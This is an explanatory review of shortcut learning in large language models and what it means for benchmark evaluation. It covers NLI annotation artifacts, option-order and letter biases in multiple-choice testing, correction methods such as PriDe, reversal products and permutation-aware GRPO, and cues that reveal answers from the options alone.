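# Shortcut learning in large language models and what it means for evaluation

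## What a shortcut is and how a test exposes one

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Researchers compare models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and people treat the scores as measures of abilities such as reading comprehension or knowledge of physics. A shortcut is a decision rule that scores well on a test by relying on a cue instead of the ability the test's makers meant to measure, so a model with a high score may not have that ability. For example, if the longest option in an exam is usually right, a candidate can pass by always picking it, and the score will look the same as one earned by knowing the subject.

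The usual reference for the idea is *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), by Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but dropped to random guessing when the shapes changed places, because it had sorted the pictures by location. Location, shape and the number of white pixels all gave the right answer in training, so nothing in the training pictures ruled this out. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that works on the training data and on test data from the same source, but fails when conditions change. One real case they give is a pneumonia detector that identified the hospital from marks on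 the X-ray, such as a metal token, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (2022), a survey by Du, He and colleagues, lists an older name, the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do simple intellectual tasks but was reacting to its handler's involuntary cues.

### Early cases in language

In language, the best-known early cases come from natural language inference. A model gets two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and has to say whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. The crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses for the large datasets often contradicted a premise by adding a negation, or by writing about a cat when the premise was a photo caption about a dog. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language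 Inference Data*, trained a simple word-counting classifier to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. It labeled 67% of one dataset, SNLI, correctly, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a more varied dataset, it reached about 53%.

They then split the test questions into those the premise-blind classifier got right and those it got wrong. On SNLI, the best of three full models scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. Gururangan and colleagues took this as a sign that the models depend heavily on the cues. They may be right, but the second group could also be harder for reasons unrelated to the cues, and 72.7% is still well above chance.

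In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models answered "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis also appeared in the premise. For the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", this rule gives the right answer if the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" but the wrong one if it is "The actor was paid by the judge". MultiNLI's training set had 2,158 examples that fit the rule and only 261 that contradicted it, so training did little to discourage it. McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 sentence pairs. In half of them, this rule or one of two narrower versions of it gave the right answer, and in the other half it gave the wrong one. Four models trained on MultiNLI were almost always right on the first half but mostly scored under 10% on the second, where random guessing would score 50%.

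### When a correlation is no fault

Some cues are part of what words mean, and researchers disagree about which of these cues count as shortcuts. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the strictest view in *Competency Problems*. They argue that in a test of language understanding, no single word should carry any information about the label. That is, p(y | xᵢ), the probability of label y given that word xᵢ is present, should be the same for every label. "Amazing" usually appears in favorable film reviews, but a competent reader also understands "hardly amazing". They grant that the word is a useful feature if the goal is only to sort reviews.

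Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, responds with the example "the pizza was amazing". If the reviewers in a dataset happen to like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" will correlate with praise. The sentence is still praise if "pizza" becomes "movie", but it is no longer praise if "amazing" becomes "greasy". Only "pizza" is a troubling cue, because the label does not depend on it and other reviewers may not like pizza. Eisenstein also uses a toy grammar to show that Gardner's condition holds for every word only if plain and negated phrases are perfectly balanced, which almost never happens in real text. A correlation can therefore raise suspicion, but calling it spurious requires knowledge of the task. Eisenstein's argument is the stronger one, at least for judging test scores, because whether a cue makes a shortcut depends on what the test is for.

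### How researchers question a language model

Most of the tests below use multiple-choice questions, in which one option is correct and the others are distractors. With four options, random guessing scores 25% on average.

Testers commonly get a multiple-choice answer from a model in one of two ways. The first uses the probabilities the model assigns to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The tester ends the prompt with "Answer:" and compares the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D. If C has the highest, say 0.46, it counts as the answer, though the model has written nothing. In the second, the tester lets the model write a response and finds the letter in the text.

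The prompt may include demonstrations, which are example inputs with their labels, placed before the question. It may also ask the model to write out steps before it answers, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. A reasoning model is trained to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and often has a setting for how much reasoning to do. For example, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) compared models with this setting at "none" and "medium" in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*.

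The early inference models had trained on each dataset's own examples, so they could learn its quirks. Current models often answer benchmark questions without such training, so any cue they use must come from elsewhere, such as the answer options, the demonstrations in the prompt or the pretraining text.

### Four tests on one question

Take an invented question:

> Ana fills a glass jar to the brim with water, seals it and leaves it in a freezer overnight. What happens to the jar?
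>
> A. It melts.
> B. It stays whole.
> C. It cracks, because water expands as it freezes.
> D. It gets lighter.

The correct answer is C. But C is also the longest option and the only one that includes an explanation, and "water in a freezer cracks the jar" is a familiar fact. A model could pick C for any of these reasons.

The oldest check is to remove the information a model should need to answer. In the example of Ana and her jar, that means deleting the question and showing the model only the four options. If the model scores above 25% over many such questions, the options contain information about the answer. Using that information can take more than spotting a superficial cue. Balepur and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored about 56% on a school science benchmark from the options alone, and that models often chose the answer by inferring the missing question.

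A low score from a model that sees only part of the input doesn't prove that a dataset is free of shortcuts, as Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. They put one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis, so that A with B meant entailment, A with D meant neutral and A with F meant contradiction, with similar sets for the other letters. Neither code word predicts the label by itself, but the pair does. Something similar happens in real data. A model given only the SNLI hypotheses scored 70.1%, and it scored 74.6% when also given the last noun of each premise, even though a word like "camera" wouldn't help a person choose the label.

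A second test changes something that should not affect the answer, such as the order of the options. If the cracking jar moves from C to A, a model that chose it before should choose it again under its new letter. If, over many questions, the chosen text changes more often than it does when the tester repeats the same prompt, then the position or letter of the options is affecting the answers. Stable answers are only weak evidence that the model isn't using a shortcut, because a model that always picks the longest option would choose the same text in any order.

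To catch that rule, the tester has to break the correlation by attaching the cue to a wrong answer. For example, the tester could shorten C to "It cracks" and lengthen D to "It gets lighter, because cold air weighs less than warm air", so that the length rule gives D. McCoy's sentence pairs work this way, and so does an experiment in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), where a planted signal agrees with the answer throughout training but no longer does at test time. The experiment measures the shortcut rate, which is the share of test answers that match the signal. Such tests give the most direct evidence that a model uses a particular cue, but they only cover cues the tester has thought of. Rewriting a question can also make it harder for reasons unrelated to the cue, so a good experiment includes a control.

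The last test changes a detail that should affect the answer. In the new version, Ana freezes an empty jar and the options stay the same. The right answer is now B. If the model still picks C, it has repeated the old answer despite the change.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, chose 600 inference examples that a model could label without the premise or from simple word patterns, then edited the context by hand so that the label changed. In one example, the hypothesis says that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise, in which she walks the ox in a green field, contradicts the hypothesis. The edited premise puts her on the ox's back in the Sahara. A model with access to the full input gave the new label in 75% to 90% of cases for seven of the eight kinds of edit. When the edit changed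 "neutral" to "entailment", it gave the new label in only 42% of cases.

When a model repeats its old answer after the input changes, the test doesn't show why. The model may have recalled the familiar fact, chosen the long option for its length or missed the word "empty". A model can also pass the test while using a shortcut. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) automated the test by swapping in a premise from an unrelated example, after which the model should normally stop predicting entailment or contradiction. They point out that a model using the word-overlap rule would do almost perfectly, since unrelated sentences share few words.

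### Availability and reliance

Hiding the question can show that a cue is available, meaning that the test could be answered from it. This doesn't establish that a model relies on the cue, meaning that its answers in the normal test depend on it.

Suppose a test has 100 four-option questions, each with one option noticeably longer than the others, and the long option is correct in 40 of them. Two models first see only the options, and both score 40% by always picking the long one. Then they see the questions as well. The first model works out 76 answers and guesses randomly on the other 24, getting 6 more right, for a total of 82. The second works out 70 and picks the long option on the other 30. If that option is correct 40% of the time there too, the model gets 12 more right and also totals 82. Finally, the tester rewrites the options so that the long one is always wrong.

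| | Options alone | Normal test | Long option always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 40% | 82% | 82% |
| Second model | 40% | 82% | 70% |

The first model can use the cue but never does when it has the question. Neither of the first two columns distinguishes it from the second model. Subtracting 40 from 82 doesn't make sense either. The second model would have gotten 7 or 8 of those 30 questions right by blind guessing, so the cue added only about 4.5 points even to its normal score.

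Real data show the same split. Elazar and colleagues found that a model trained on only part of the input could score 98.5% on SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension benchmark. Yet when the researchers swapped part of the input, models trained on all of it changed their answers in about 98% of cases or more. On MultiNLI the cue was weaker, with models trained on the hypothesis alone scoring at most 61.7%, but the full models changed their answers much less often, in only 47% to 82% of cases depending on the model.

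In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict the outcomes of UK employment claims from summaries written after the judgment. Phrases in these summaries, such as "claimant failed to", can reveal the result. A classifier given only 200 such phrases scored 56.07 on Macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives each kind of outcome equal weight. One given the full vocabulary scored 62.27, which fell to 60.85 when the researchers masked the 200 phrases at test time. Watson and colleagues rightly call this drop evidence of reliance on the phrases, but it is only 1.42 points. The drop may understate that reliance, because another language model chose the phrases, and a law professor agreed with its choices only 53% of the time in a small check.

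*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), by Xu and Gao, gives the clearest separation so far between a shortcut and the intended skill. It studies language models that read the log of an AI agent's run and name the step where it went wrong. In 310 of 311 logs from one benchmark, the written reasoning stopped right after the faulty step, an unintended result of how the benchmark's builders had inserted the errors. Always picking the last step with reasoning was therefore right 99.7% of the time. GPT-4.1 scored 58.8% without fine-tuning, while small models fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels scored 99.7% or more.

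Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning after the error, which moved the cue and left the error where it was. GPT-4.1 lost 4 points, Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9, and the fine-tuned models lost between 31 and 99. A control classifier that could not detect where the reasoning stopped lost 9 points on the same text, so the added words explain little of the larger falls. At most 8.4% of the fine-tuned models' answers moved to the new last step, and most of their errors landed elsewhere in the later part of the log. If Xu and Gao had counted only the answers that moved with the cue, they would have missed most of the dependence on it.

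## Why the letter and place of an option change the answer

A tester can change an option's letter and its place in the list without changing its wording. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) gives an example from a school science test. The question asks which type of energy a radiator gives off, and the options are heat, light, solar and electrical. Phi-3-mini, a small open model, correctly answers A when heat is option A. When the researchers rotate the options so that heat is B, C or D, the model still answers A, which now means electrical, solar or light. In those three orders, the letter beside "heat" gets a probability of 0.44, 0.44 and 0.32, and A gets the rest. The text of the options therefore affects the model's output, but not enough to overcome its bias toward A.

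Any such change is option-order bias, and it has two suspected causes. One is a letter prior, a preference for a letter regardless of the text beside it. The model answers with a token, and the token A may start out more probable than the token D. The other is a preference for a place in the list, such as first or last, regardless of its label. In an ordinary test A always comes first, so either cause could explain the radiator example.

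### Separating the letter from the place

The best-known attempt to tell the two apart comes from Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*. They tested 20 models on three benchmarks. One was MMLU, a large set of exam questions from 57 subjects. They first showed the size of the problem by moving every correct answer to the same letter. These are the accuracies for three of the models, in percent:

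| Model | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Falcon-40B (instruction-tuned) | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo beats Llama-30B by 14 points in the original order, but Llama-30B overtakes it when all the correct answers are moved to A. A model that always answered A would score 100% in the second column, so the high scores in this table don't show hidden knowledge.

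Models of different sizes from the same family had different favorite letters, even though they were trained on the same data. This suggests that a model's favorite is not just the letter that is most often correct in its training text. Adding five demonstrations to the prompt could also change the favorite. Llama-30B, for example, went from avoiding C to favoring it.

Zheng and colleagues tested two changes to the prompt to separate the effect of an option's letter from that of its position. In one, they shuffled the labels, for example to B, D, A, C, so that any letter could appear on any line. In the other, they removed the labels and had the model choose the option's text. They computed accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer is A, B, C or D, and used the standard deviation of the four accuracies to measure bias. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, the standard deviation was 5.5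 points with normal labels, 5.1 with shuffled labels and 1.0 with no labels. Because the bias persisted when letters were no longer tied to positions and nearly disappeared without letters, they concluded that the letter prior is the main cause.

The evidence supports that conclusion well for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but less well in general. Averaged over the 20 models, removing the labels roughly halved the spread on MMLU, from 12.4 to 6.0 points. For Llama-30B, the spread fell only from 8.5 to 7.0 points, and for Llama-2-70B it rose from 4.1 to 4.9. Without letters, the researchers also had to determine the open models' answers by comparing the probabilities of the full option texts, and that change may itself have affected the bias.

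A different experiment suggests that an option's place matters more than its letter. In *Unveiling Selection Biases*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked each question twice and counted how often the chosen text changed. Take the question about Ana's jar, where "It cracks" is option C on the third line. The label test reverses the labels but leaves the texts in place, so "It cracks" stays on the third line but becomes B. The order test reverses the lines but keeps each label with its text, so "It cracks" is still C but moves up to the second line. The researchers ran both tests on PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5, using six benchmarks. In 17 of the 18 pairs of model and benchmark, reversing the lines changed more answers than reversing the labels did. For Gemini Pro on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, reversing the lines changed 15.7% of answers, while reversing the labels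 changed 5.7%. The three Llama 2 models showed no consistent pattern.

The two studies apparently found opposite results for GPT-3.5, but they measured different things. Zheng and colleagues measured the model's overall lean across the benchmark, while Wei and colleagues counted individual changes in its answers. If the model favors the first line on some questions and the last line on others, many answers will change when the lines move, but the overall lean will be close to zero. A preference for one letter that is similar on every question would show up more clearly in the overall lean.

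An option's place can change the answer even without letters. In *Maya a1*, Khan and Logesh L (2026) studied Laya, a small decision model that never generates a letter. It places an identical marker before each option, computes a score at each marker and picks the option with the highest score. They asked it 951 questions with the options in several orders, and its choice changed on 25.8% of them. Laya works differently from a chatbot, so this shows only that a preference for certain places can arise without letters, not how much of a chatbot's bias comes from such a preference.

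### Why close questions change most

Neither cause explains why a model's answer changes on some questions and not others. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, studied this with GPT-4 and InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, on five sets of questions. Using the answer key, they chose for each question the order that would help the model most and the order that would hurt it most. On a set of logical deduction puzzles, GPT-4 normally scored 92.3%, with a range of 84.2% to 97.3% across these orders. InstructGPT normally scored 64.0%, with a range of 24.6% to 98.7%. GPT-4 had the narrower range on all five sets.

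The width of the range is the share of questions that the model gets right in one order and wrong in another, which is 74% for InstructGPT on these puzzles. Shuffling a test once would not change the score this much, because the most helpful order can differ from question to question.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka conjectured that order matters when a model is uncertain between its two or three leading options, and the placement of those options then affects which one it picks. Several of their findings fit this. The range was wider on tasks with more errors. More than 60% of the questions on which GPT-4 was sensitive to order also showed this sensitivity in InstructGPT. Many of these questions had two similar leading options. For example, one asked what most items in shops are even during a sale, and offered both "overpriced" and "expensive". In that case, a change of answer may reflect a poor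 question as much as a weak model. They also asked the models whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer, and got "yes" for over 94% of the sensitive questions. This figure is hard to interpret without the rate for the other questions, because a model might answer "yes" to almost anything.

The bias was strongest when the two leading options were first and last in the list, and weakest when they were next to each other near the top. When the researchers fixed them in the second arrangement and shuffled only the other options, between 1% and 38% of the original range remained, depending on the task and model.

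### How a model arrives at a letter

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to find the right text and then produce its letter. Researchers call the second step symbol binding. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, isolated it with a task that requires almost no knowledge. The prompt states that corn is yellow, asks what color corn is and offers four colors. All the models they tested could produce the word "yellow", but some could not reliably give its letter. The base version of Olmo 7B, an open model, learned to do so rather suddenly, going from near chance to near 100% on this task between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps.

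The researchers then looked for where in a model the choice of letter is made. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a long list of numbers, the hidden state, at every token. They ran the instruction-tuned version of Olmo, which has 32 layers, on a question with the correct answer at A, and again on the same question with the correct answer at B. They then repeated the first run, replacing the hidden state at the last token with the one from the second run, one layer at a time. The answer stayed at A when they replaced it at an early layer, but switched to B when they replaced it at layer 24. Most of this effect came from a single attention head, a component that carries information from one token to another.

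Wiegreffe and colleagues also converted the hidden states at each layer directly into token probabilities, as if the model had stopped there. The correct letter gained most of its lead at layers 26 and 29, a little after layer 24. When the labels were Q, Z, R and X, the intermediate layers first gave noticeable probability to A, B, C and D, though none of these letters labeled an option. The model switched to the correct label only at layer 29. Qwen 2.5 1.5B showed the same pattern, and it also favored A early on under ordinary labels.

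So the usual letters can start with higher scores for reasons unrelated to the question, which is roughly how a letter prior would appear inside the model. Wiegreffe and colleagues also found that Olmo's scores for the four letters were closer together on benchmarks it found hard, even when its answer was correct, so a small initial advantage could more easily decide the answer there. But they only traced questions that the model got right with the answer at either letter, so they did not observe a letter prior causing a mistake.

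### How often answers change, and where they go

Ok and colleagues resolved the disagreement between the two measures of bias mathematically. Suppose a tester asks every four-option question four times, rotating the options so that each text appears once under each letter, A to D. A question flips if the model doesn't choose the same text all four times. The flip rate, F, is the share of questions that flip.

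If a question doesn't flip, the chosen text visits every letter once, so the model gives one answer of A, one of B, one of C and one of D. Questions like this always spread their answers evenly, whether the chosen text is right or wrong. Any unevenness must therefore come from the flipping questions. Let g(A) be the share of their answers that fall on A. The share of all answers that fall on A is then

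> f(A) = (1 − F) × ¼ + F × g(A)

Subtracting ¼ from both sides gives

> f(A) − ¼ = F × (g(A) − ¼)

The same equation holds for B, C and D. Each letter's distance from an even share is F times what it is among the flipping questions alone, so the standard deviation over the letters is F times as large too:

> spread of all answers = flip rate × spread of the flipping questions' answers

Ok and colleagues call the last term the positional skew. The identity requires no answer key, and it holds for any number of options, provided every text appears equally often at every letter.

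Suppose a test has 100 questions, giving 400 answers over the four rotations. For the first model, 30 questions flip, and their 120 answers are 40% A, 30% B, 20% C and 10% D. For the second model, only 10 questions flip, but 33 of their 40 answers are A.

| Number of answers | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model, 70 stable questions | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| First model, 30 flipping questions | 48 | 36 | 24 | 12 |
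| First model, total | 118 | 106 | 94 | 82 |
| Second model, 90 stable questions | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Second model, 10 flipping questions | 33 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Second model, total | 123 | 95 | 92 | 90 |

Among the first model's flipping answers, the shares for the four options are 15, 5, 5 and 15 percentage points away from an even 25%. The skew is the standard deviation, the square root of (0.15² + 0.05² + 0.05² + 0.15²) / 4, which is 0.112. Multiplied by the flip rate of 0.30, this gives 0.034. The second model has a skew of 0.335 and a flip rate of 0.10, which also gives 0.034. The two models would get the same score on a single measure of bias, though order changes three times as many answers in the first. Among real models, Qwen2.5-72B on a test of physical common sense and Llama-3.2-3B on a test of logic had nearly the same overall spread, from opposite combinations of skew and flip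 rate.

If the tester computes Zheng and colleagues' measure over balanced rotations, it equals the flip rate times the spread across letters in accuracy on the questions whose answers flip. So it also mixes how often answers change with how strongly they favor particular letters.

Accuracy puts a ceiling on the flip rate. Only one text is correct, so a question that flips must be wrong in at least one of its rotations. A model that is 90% accurate on the 100 questions gives 40 wrong answers out of 400, and at most 40 questions can flip. In general, with K options,

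> flip rate ≤ K × (1 − accuracy)

and of course it can't exceed 1. A four-option test leaves the flip rate completely free until accuracy passes 75%.

Ok and colleagues measured both factors for 41 open-weight models on 12 benchmarks. Across model-benchmark pairs, the rank correlation between flip rate and accuracy was −0.95. The ceiling explains part of this, but the correlation was still −0.88 among four-option pairs with accuracy of 75% or less, where the ceiling imposes no limit. The correlation also held when they measured flips on one set of questions and accuracy on another. Positional skew correlated much more weakly with accuracy, at −0.33.

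Their data also support the conjecture about uncertainty. For a random flipping question and a random stable question from the same test, the chance that the flipping one has the smaller gap between its two most probable options is typically about 85%. Low accuracy alone doesn't explain this pattern, because the figure is still 76% among questions the model gets wrong in every rotation, where flipping means moving between different wrong answers.

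Ok and colleagues estimated each model's letter prior from 5% of the questions. On the rest, the answers that changed when the options were rotated leaned toward the letters the model favored. Dividing the model's probabilities by the prior reduced this skew, while dividing by the same values assigned to the wrong letters increased it. Because A is always the first option in these rotations, the estimated prior also includes any consistent preference for a position.

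Testing only four rotations of the options misses some flips. Where Ok and colleagues ran all 24 possible orders, 47% of questions flipped on average, compared with 38% over the four rotations. Commercial models can also give different answers to an identical prompt. GPT-6.1 Sol changed 1.7% of its answers when the researchers repeated a prompt and 1.6% when they reordered the options, so its flips are not evidence of option-order bias. Reordering clearly increased the rate of changed answers only for GPT-6 Luna, from 16.8% with repeated prompts to 21.0%.

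### PriDe: dividing out the letter prior

If a model prefers some letters regardless of the question, one can try to measure that preference and remove it. PriDe, the method that Zheng and colleagues proposed, assumes that the probability of a letter is proportional to a product:

> P(letter) ∝ prior of the letter × score of the text beside it

It also assumes that neither factor depends on the order of the options. Over a full set of rotations, each letter is paired with each text once. The product of all the probabilities that A received therefore contains each text's score once, and the same is true for B, C and D. Since the text scores are a common factor, the products differ only because of the letters' priors.

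For example, suppose a question has two options, the prior is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and the text scores are 0.55 for the correct text and 0.45 for the wrong one. With the correct text at A, the products are 0.33 for A and 0.18 for B, or probabilities of about 0.65 and 0.35. With the correct text at B, the products are 0.27 and 0.22, or probabilities of about 0.55 and 0.45. The model answers A both times, so swapping the options changes its answer from the correct text to the wrong one. Multiplying the two probabilities for A and taking the square root gives about 0.6, and doing the same for B gives about 0.4, which recovers the prior. Dividing the second pair of probabilities by this prior gives about 0.9 for A and 1.1 for B, so the answer changes to B, the correct text.

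The full procedure needs no answer key:

1. Pick a small sample of the test questions, for example 5%.
2. Ask each of them in every rotation, and average the logarithm of each letter's probability over the rotations. Converting the averages back into probabilities that sum to 1 gives the letter prior for that question.
3. Average these priors over the sample.
4. Ask every other question once, divide each letter's probability by the average prior, and choose the letter with the largest result.

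The answer to each sampled question comes from the average over its rotations. With four options and a 5% sample, the whole test takes 1.15 times as many queries as asking each question once.

On ARC-Challenge, PriDe with a 5% sample reduced the spread of accuracy across the letters by 5.6 points on average over the 20 models and raised accuracy by 1.3 points. Asking every question in all four rotations and averaging the probabilities reduced the spread by 8.6 points and raised accuracy by 5.7, but took four times the normal computation. A prior estimated on one subject worked reasonably well on others, though it could slightly lower accuracy when the subjects were very different.

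PriDe needs the model's probability for each option letter, and Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) point out in *GYROval* that companies rarely expose these probabilities for the models they host. Zheng and colleagues got around this for GPT-3.5 Turbo by sampling 100 answers per prompt, but that loses much of PriDe's efficiency. For most hosted models, the practical remedy is to ask each question several times with the options in different orders.

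### Combining an order with its reversal

Wei and colleagues proposed a correction in which the model answers every question twice, once with the options in a given order and once with that order reversed. They multiply the two probabilities the model gave each option's text and choose the text with the largest product. On GPT-3.5, this raised MMLU accuracy about 2.5 points above the average of the two runs.

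How much of a letter preference this removes depends on how the preference is spread across the letters. Multiplying probabilities is the same as adding their logarithms, so a letter preference can be treated as a bonus that each letter adds to the log probability of its text. Reversing four options swaps A with D and B with C, so the texts that start at A and D each get the A and D bonuses, and the other two each get the B and C bonuses.

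Suppose the bonuses fall steadily from A to D: 3, 1, −1, −3. A text that moves from A to D gets a total of 3 − 3 = 0, and a text that moves from B to C gets 1 − 1 = 0. Every text gets the same total, so the preference cancels. If instead A has a bonus of 2 and the other letters have none, texts that start at A or D get a total of 2, while texts that start at B or C get 0. The preference for A has become a preference for the outer letters over the inner ones.

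Ok and colleagues checked this by adding preferences of known shape to their models' stored scores on MMLU. A preference that changed steadily from A to D altered none of the answers given by the reversal product. When they added a preference for the outer letters, almost all of it remained. PriDe largely removed preferences of every shape they tried. On average, the reversal product leaves about half of the models' own preferences, measured by the standard deviation across letters.

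### What the corrections leave behind

Ok and colleagues then compared the two corrections on the same questions, using benchmarks with at least three options. In the table below, the accuracy range is the gap between a model's accuracy when every correct answer is at the letter where the model scores highest and its accuracy when every correct answer is at the letter where it scores lowest. Rank reversals are the share of model pairs whose order on a benchmark depends on the rotation. The changes in flip rate and skew are geometric means over model-benchmark pairs.

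| | Flip rate | Positional skew | Accuracy range | Rank reversals | Accuracy | Questions with a stable wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | – | 16.7 points | 15.4% | – | – |
| PriDe | 0% | −32% | 9.6 points | 15.4% | +0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Reversal product | −42% | −24% | 8.2 points | 10.6% | +2.8 points | +6.2 points |
| PriDe, then reversal product | −42% | −37% | 5.3 points | 10.6% | +2.9 points | +6.6 points |

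PriDe and the reversal product do about equally well on the accuracy range, but PriDe leaves the flip rate almost unchanged. Under PriDe's assumptions, removing the exact prior would make a model choose the same text in every order. In practice, 3.5% of questions stopped flipping and 2.7% started. One likely reason is that PriDe applies one average prior to every question, while the pull of a letter or place varies between questions, as Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggested. Errors in estimating the prior could also contribute, and Ok and colleagues did not separate the two causes.

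The flip rate, the share of a model's answers that depend on the order of the options, matters for leaderboards because the model's accuracy in any two rotations can differ by at most that share. The reversal product reduces flips and cuts rank reversals by nearly a third. PriDe reduces neither. Running PriDe before the reversal product narrows the accuracy range more than the reversal product alone does, but it prevents no additional rank reversals.

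The last column shows that a model can flip less often and still be wrong. Suppose a model chooses "It stays whole" for Ana's jar in three rotations and "It cracks" in one. If combining orders makes it choose "It stays whole" every time, the question no longer flips, but the model is now wrong in all four rotations instead of three. About two in five of the flips that the reversal product resolved ended on a wrong answer. In nine out of ten of these cases, the model had already chosen that wrong option more often than any other, so the correction made an existing error consistent.

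Nearly two in five of these questions had no correct answers to lose, because they had been answered wrong in every rotation from the start, with the answer moving between distractors. That is partly why accuracy could still rise by 2.8 points. At the extreme, a majority vote over a fixed set of orders gives one answer per question, which brings the flip rate to zero whatever the model knows. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka tried a vote over ten random orders, and it raised InstructGPT's accuracy by up to 8 points but GPT-4's by no more than 2. A low flip rate is therefore a good result only if accuracy is also high, and Ok and colleagues are right to recommend reporting accuracy together with both factors.

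### Training against order dependence

All these corrections work on a finished model. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, tried to remove the dependence through training. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which a model generates several answers to a prompt, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Ordinary GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt, so a model can earn high rewards when the options are in a convenient order and fail when they are in another, with no penalty for the inconsistency.

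The new version presents each four-option question in five orders (the four rotations and one reversal). Each answer gets +1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong. It gets another +1 if its text is the single most common choice across all five orders, and −1 if it isn't.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers tested the result on a small version of MMLU in all 24 orders. They measured consistency as the average share of orders in which the model chose its most common text:

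| | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.2% | 68.9% |
| PriDe | 59.7% | 69.5% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 67.3% | 77.9% |
| Permutation-aware GRPO | 67.9% | 81.9% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary training on multiple-choice questions, and comparing the orders added 4 points of consistency. But the reward gives a wrong answer that agrees with the majority −1 + 1 = 0, the same as a correct answer that disagrees with it. When the majority is wrong, the bonus for agreement goes to wrong answers, so this training could make those stable too. Overall accuracy did not fall in these tests.

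After training, the model's answers still depended somewhat on the options' labels, and more on their order. On a benchmark where the model judges which of two responses is better, its verdict stayed the same for 79.0% of pairs when only the labels changed, compared with 45.5% when only the order changed.

Khan and Logesh L obtained a larger reduction with Laya. Fine-tuning it on 2,818 examples with the options in their original order cut its flip rate from 25.8% to 11.4%, and shuffling the options in the same examples cut it to 7.2%. They then changed the model so that all the options share the same position numbers and each is processed without access to the others. After fine-tuning on the same examples, only 0.5% of questions flipped, with nearly the same accuracy as the version trained on shuffled options. This suggests that changing the architecture can reduce flips more than changing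 the training data alone, at least for a small model built to choose between options.

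## Finding the answer from the options alone

Reordering the options does not remove cues in their wording. Hiding the question can reveal these cues. A model's choices-only accuracy is the share of questions it answers correctly when it sees only the options.

Suppose two test-takers see only the options from the question about Ana's jar. One picks the longest, "It cracks, because water expands as it freezes". The other notices the word "freezes", guesses that the question is about something full of water in the cold, and works out that it would crack. Both are right, but only the second needed physics. Researchers disagree about which test-taker language models resemble, and about whether the difference matters when the models can also see the question.

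### What the options can give away

Real benchmarks contain equally obvious giveaways. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. One question asks which components of eukaryotic cells are missing from bacteria. The nine wrong options list three items each, and the correct one lists six. The other question asks for the total change in entropy when a sample of nitrogen doubles its volume. The nine wrong options have a unit, such as "2.3 J/K", and the correct one is just "0".

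TruthfulQA is a benchmark of questions that people often get wrong because of a misconception. One is "Can water be turned into wine?" In the original multiple-choice version, one option begins with "No" and the other three begin with "Yes", so the "No" is the odd one out. Logic also rules out two of the "Yes" options, which credit miracles or Jesus. If either were correct, the remaining "Yes" option, which just says that water can become wine, would be correct as well, but only one option is supposed to be correct.

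In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), Alex Turner (TurnTrout online) and Mark Kurzeja estimated that these two tricks could reach 79.6% accuracy with the question hidden, compared with about 22% for random guessing. When they had Gemini 1.5 Pro apply the tricks, it scored 66.6%.

Style can also separate true answers from false ones. In a later two-option version of TruthfulQA, 25% of the true answers begin with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. A simple classifier in *Judging by the Cover* (2026) uses only six features of an answer, including its length, negations and hedging, and scores 68.9%, where chance is 50%. The same features separate true from made-up answers almost perfectly in part of another benchmark, HaluEval, mainly because the answers differ in length.

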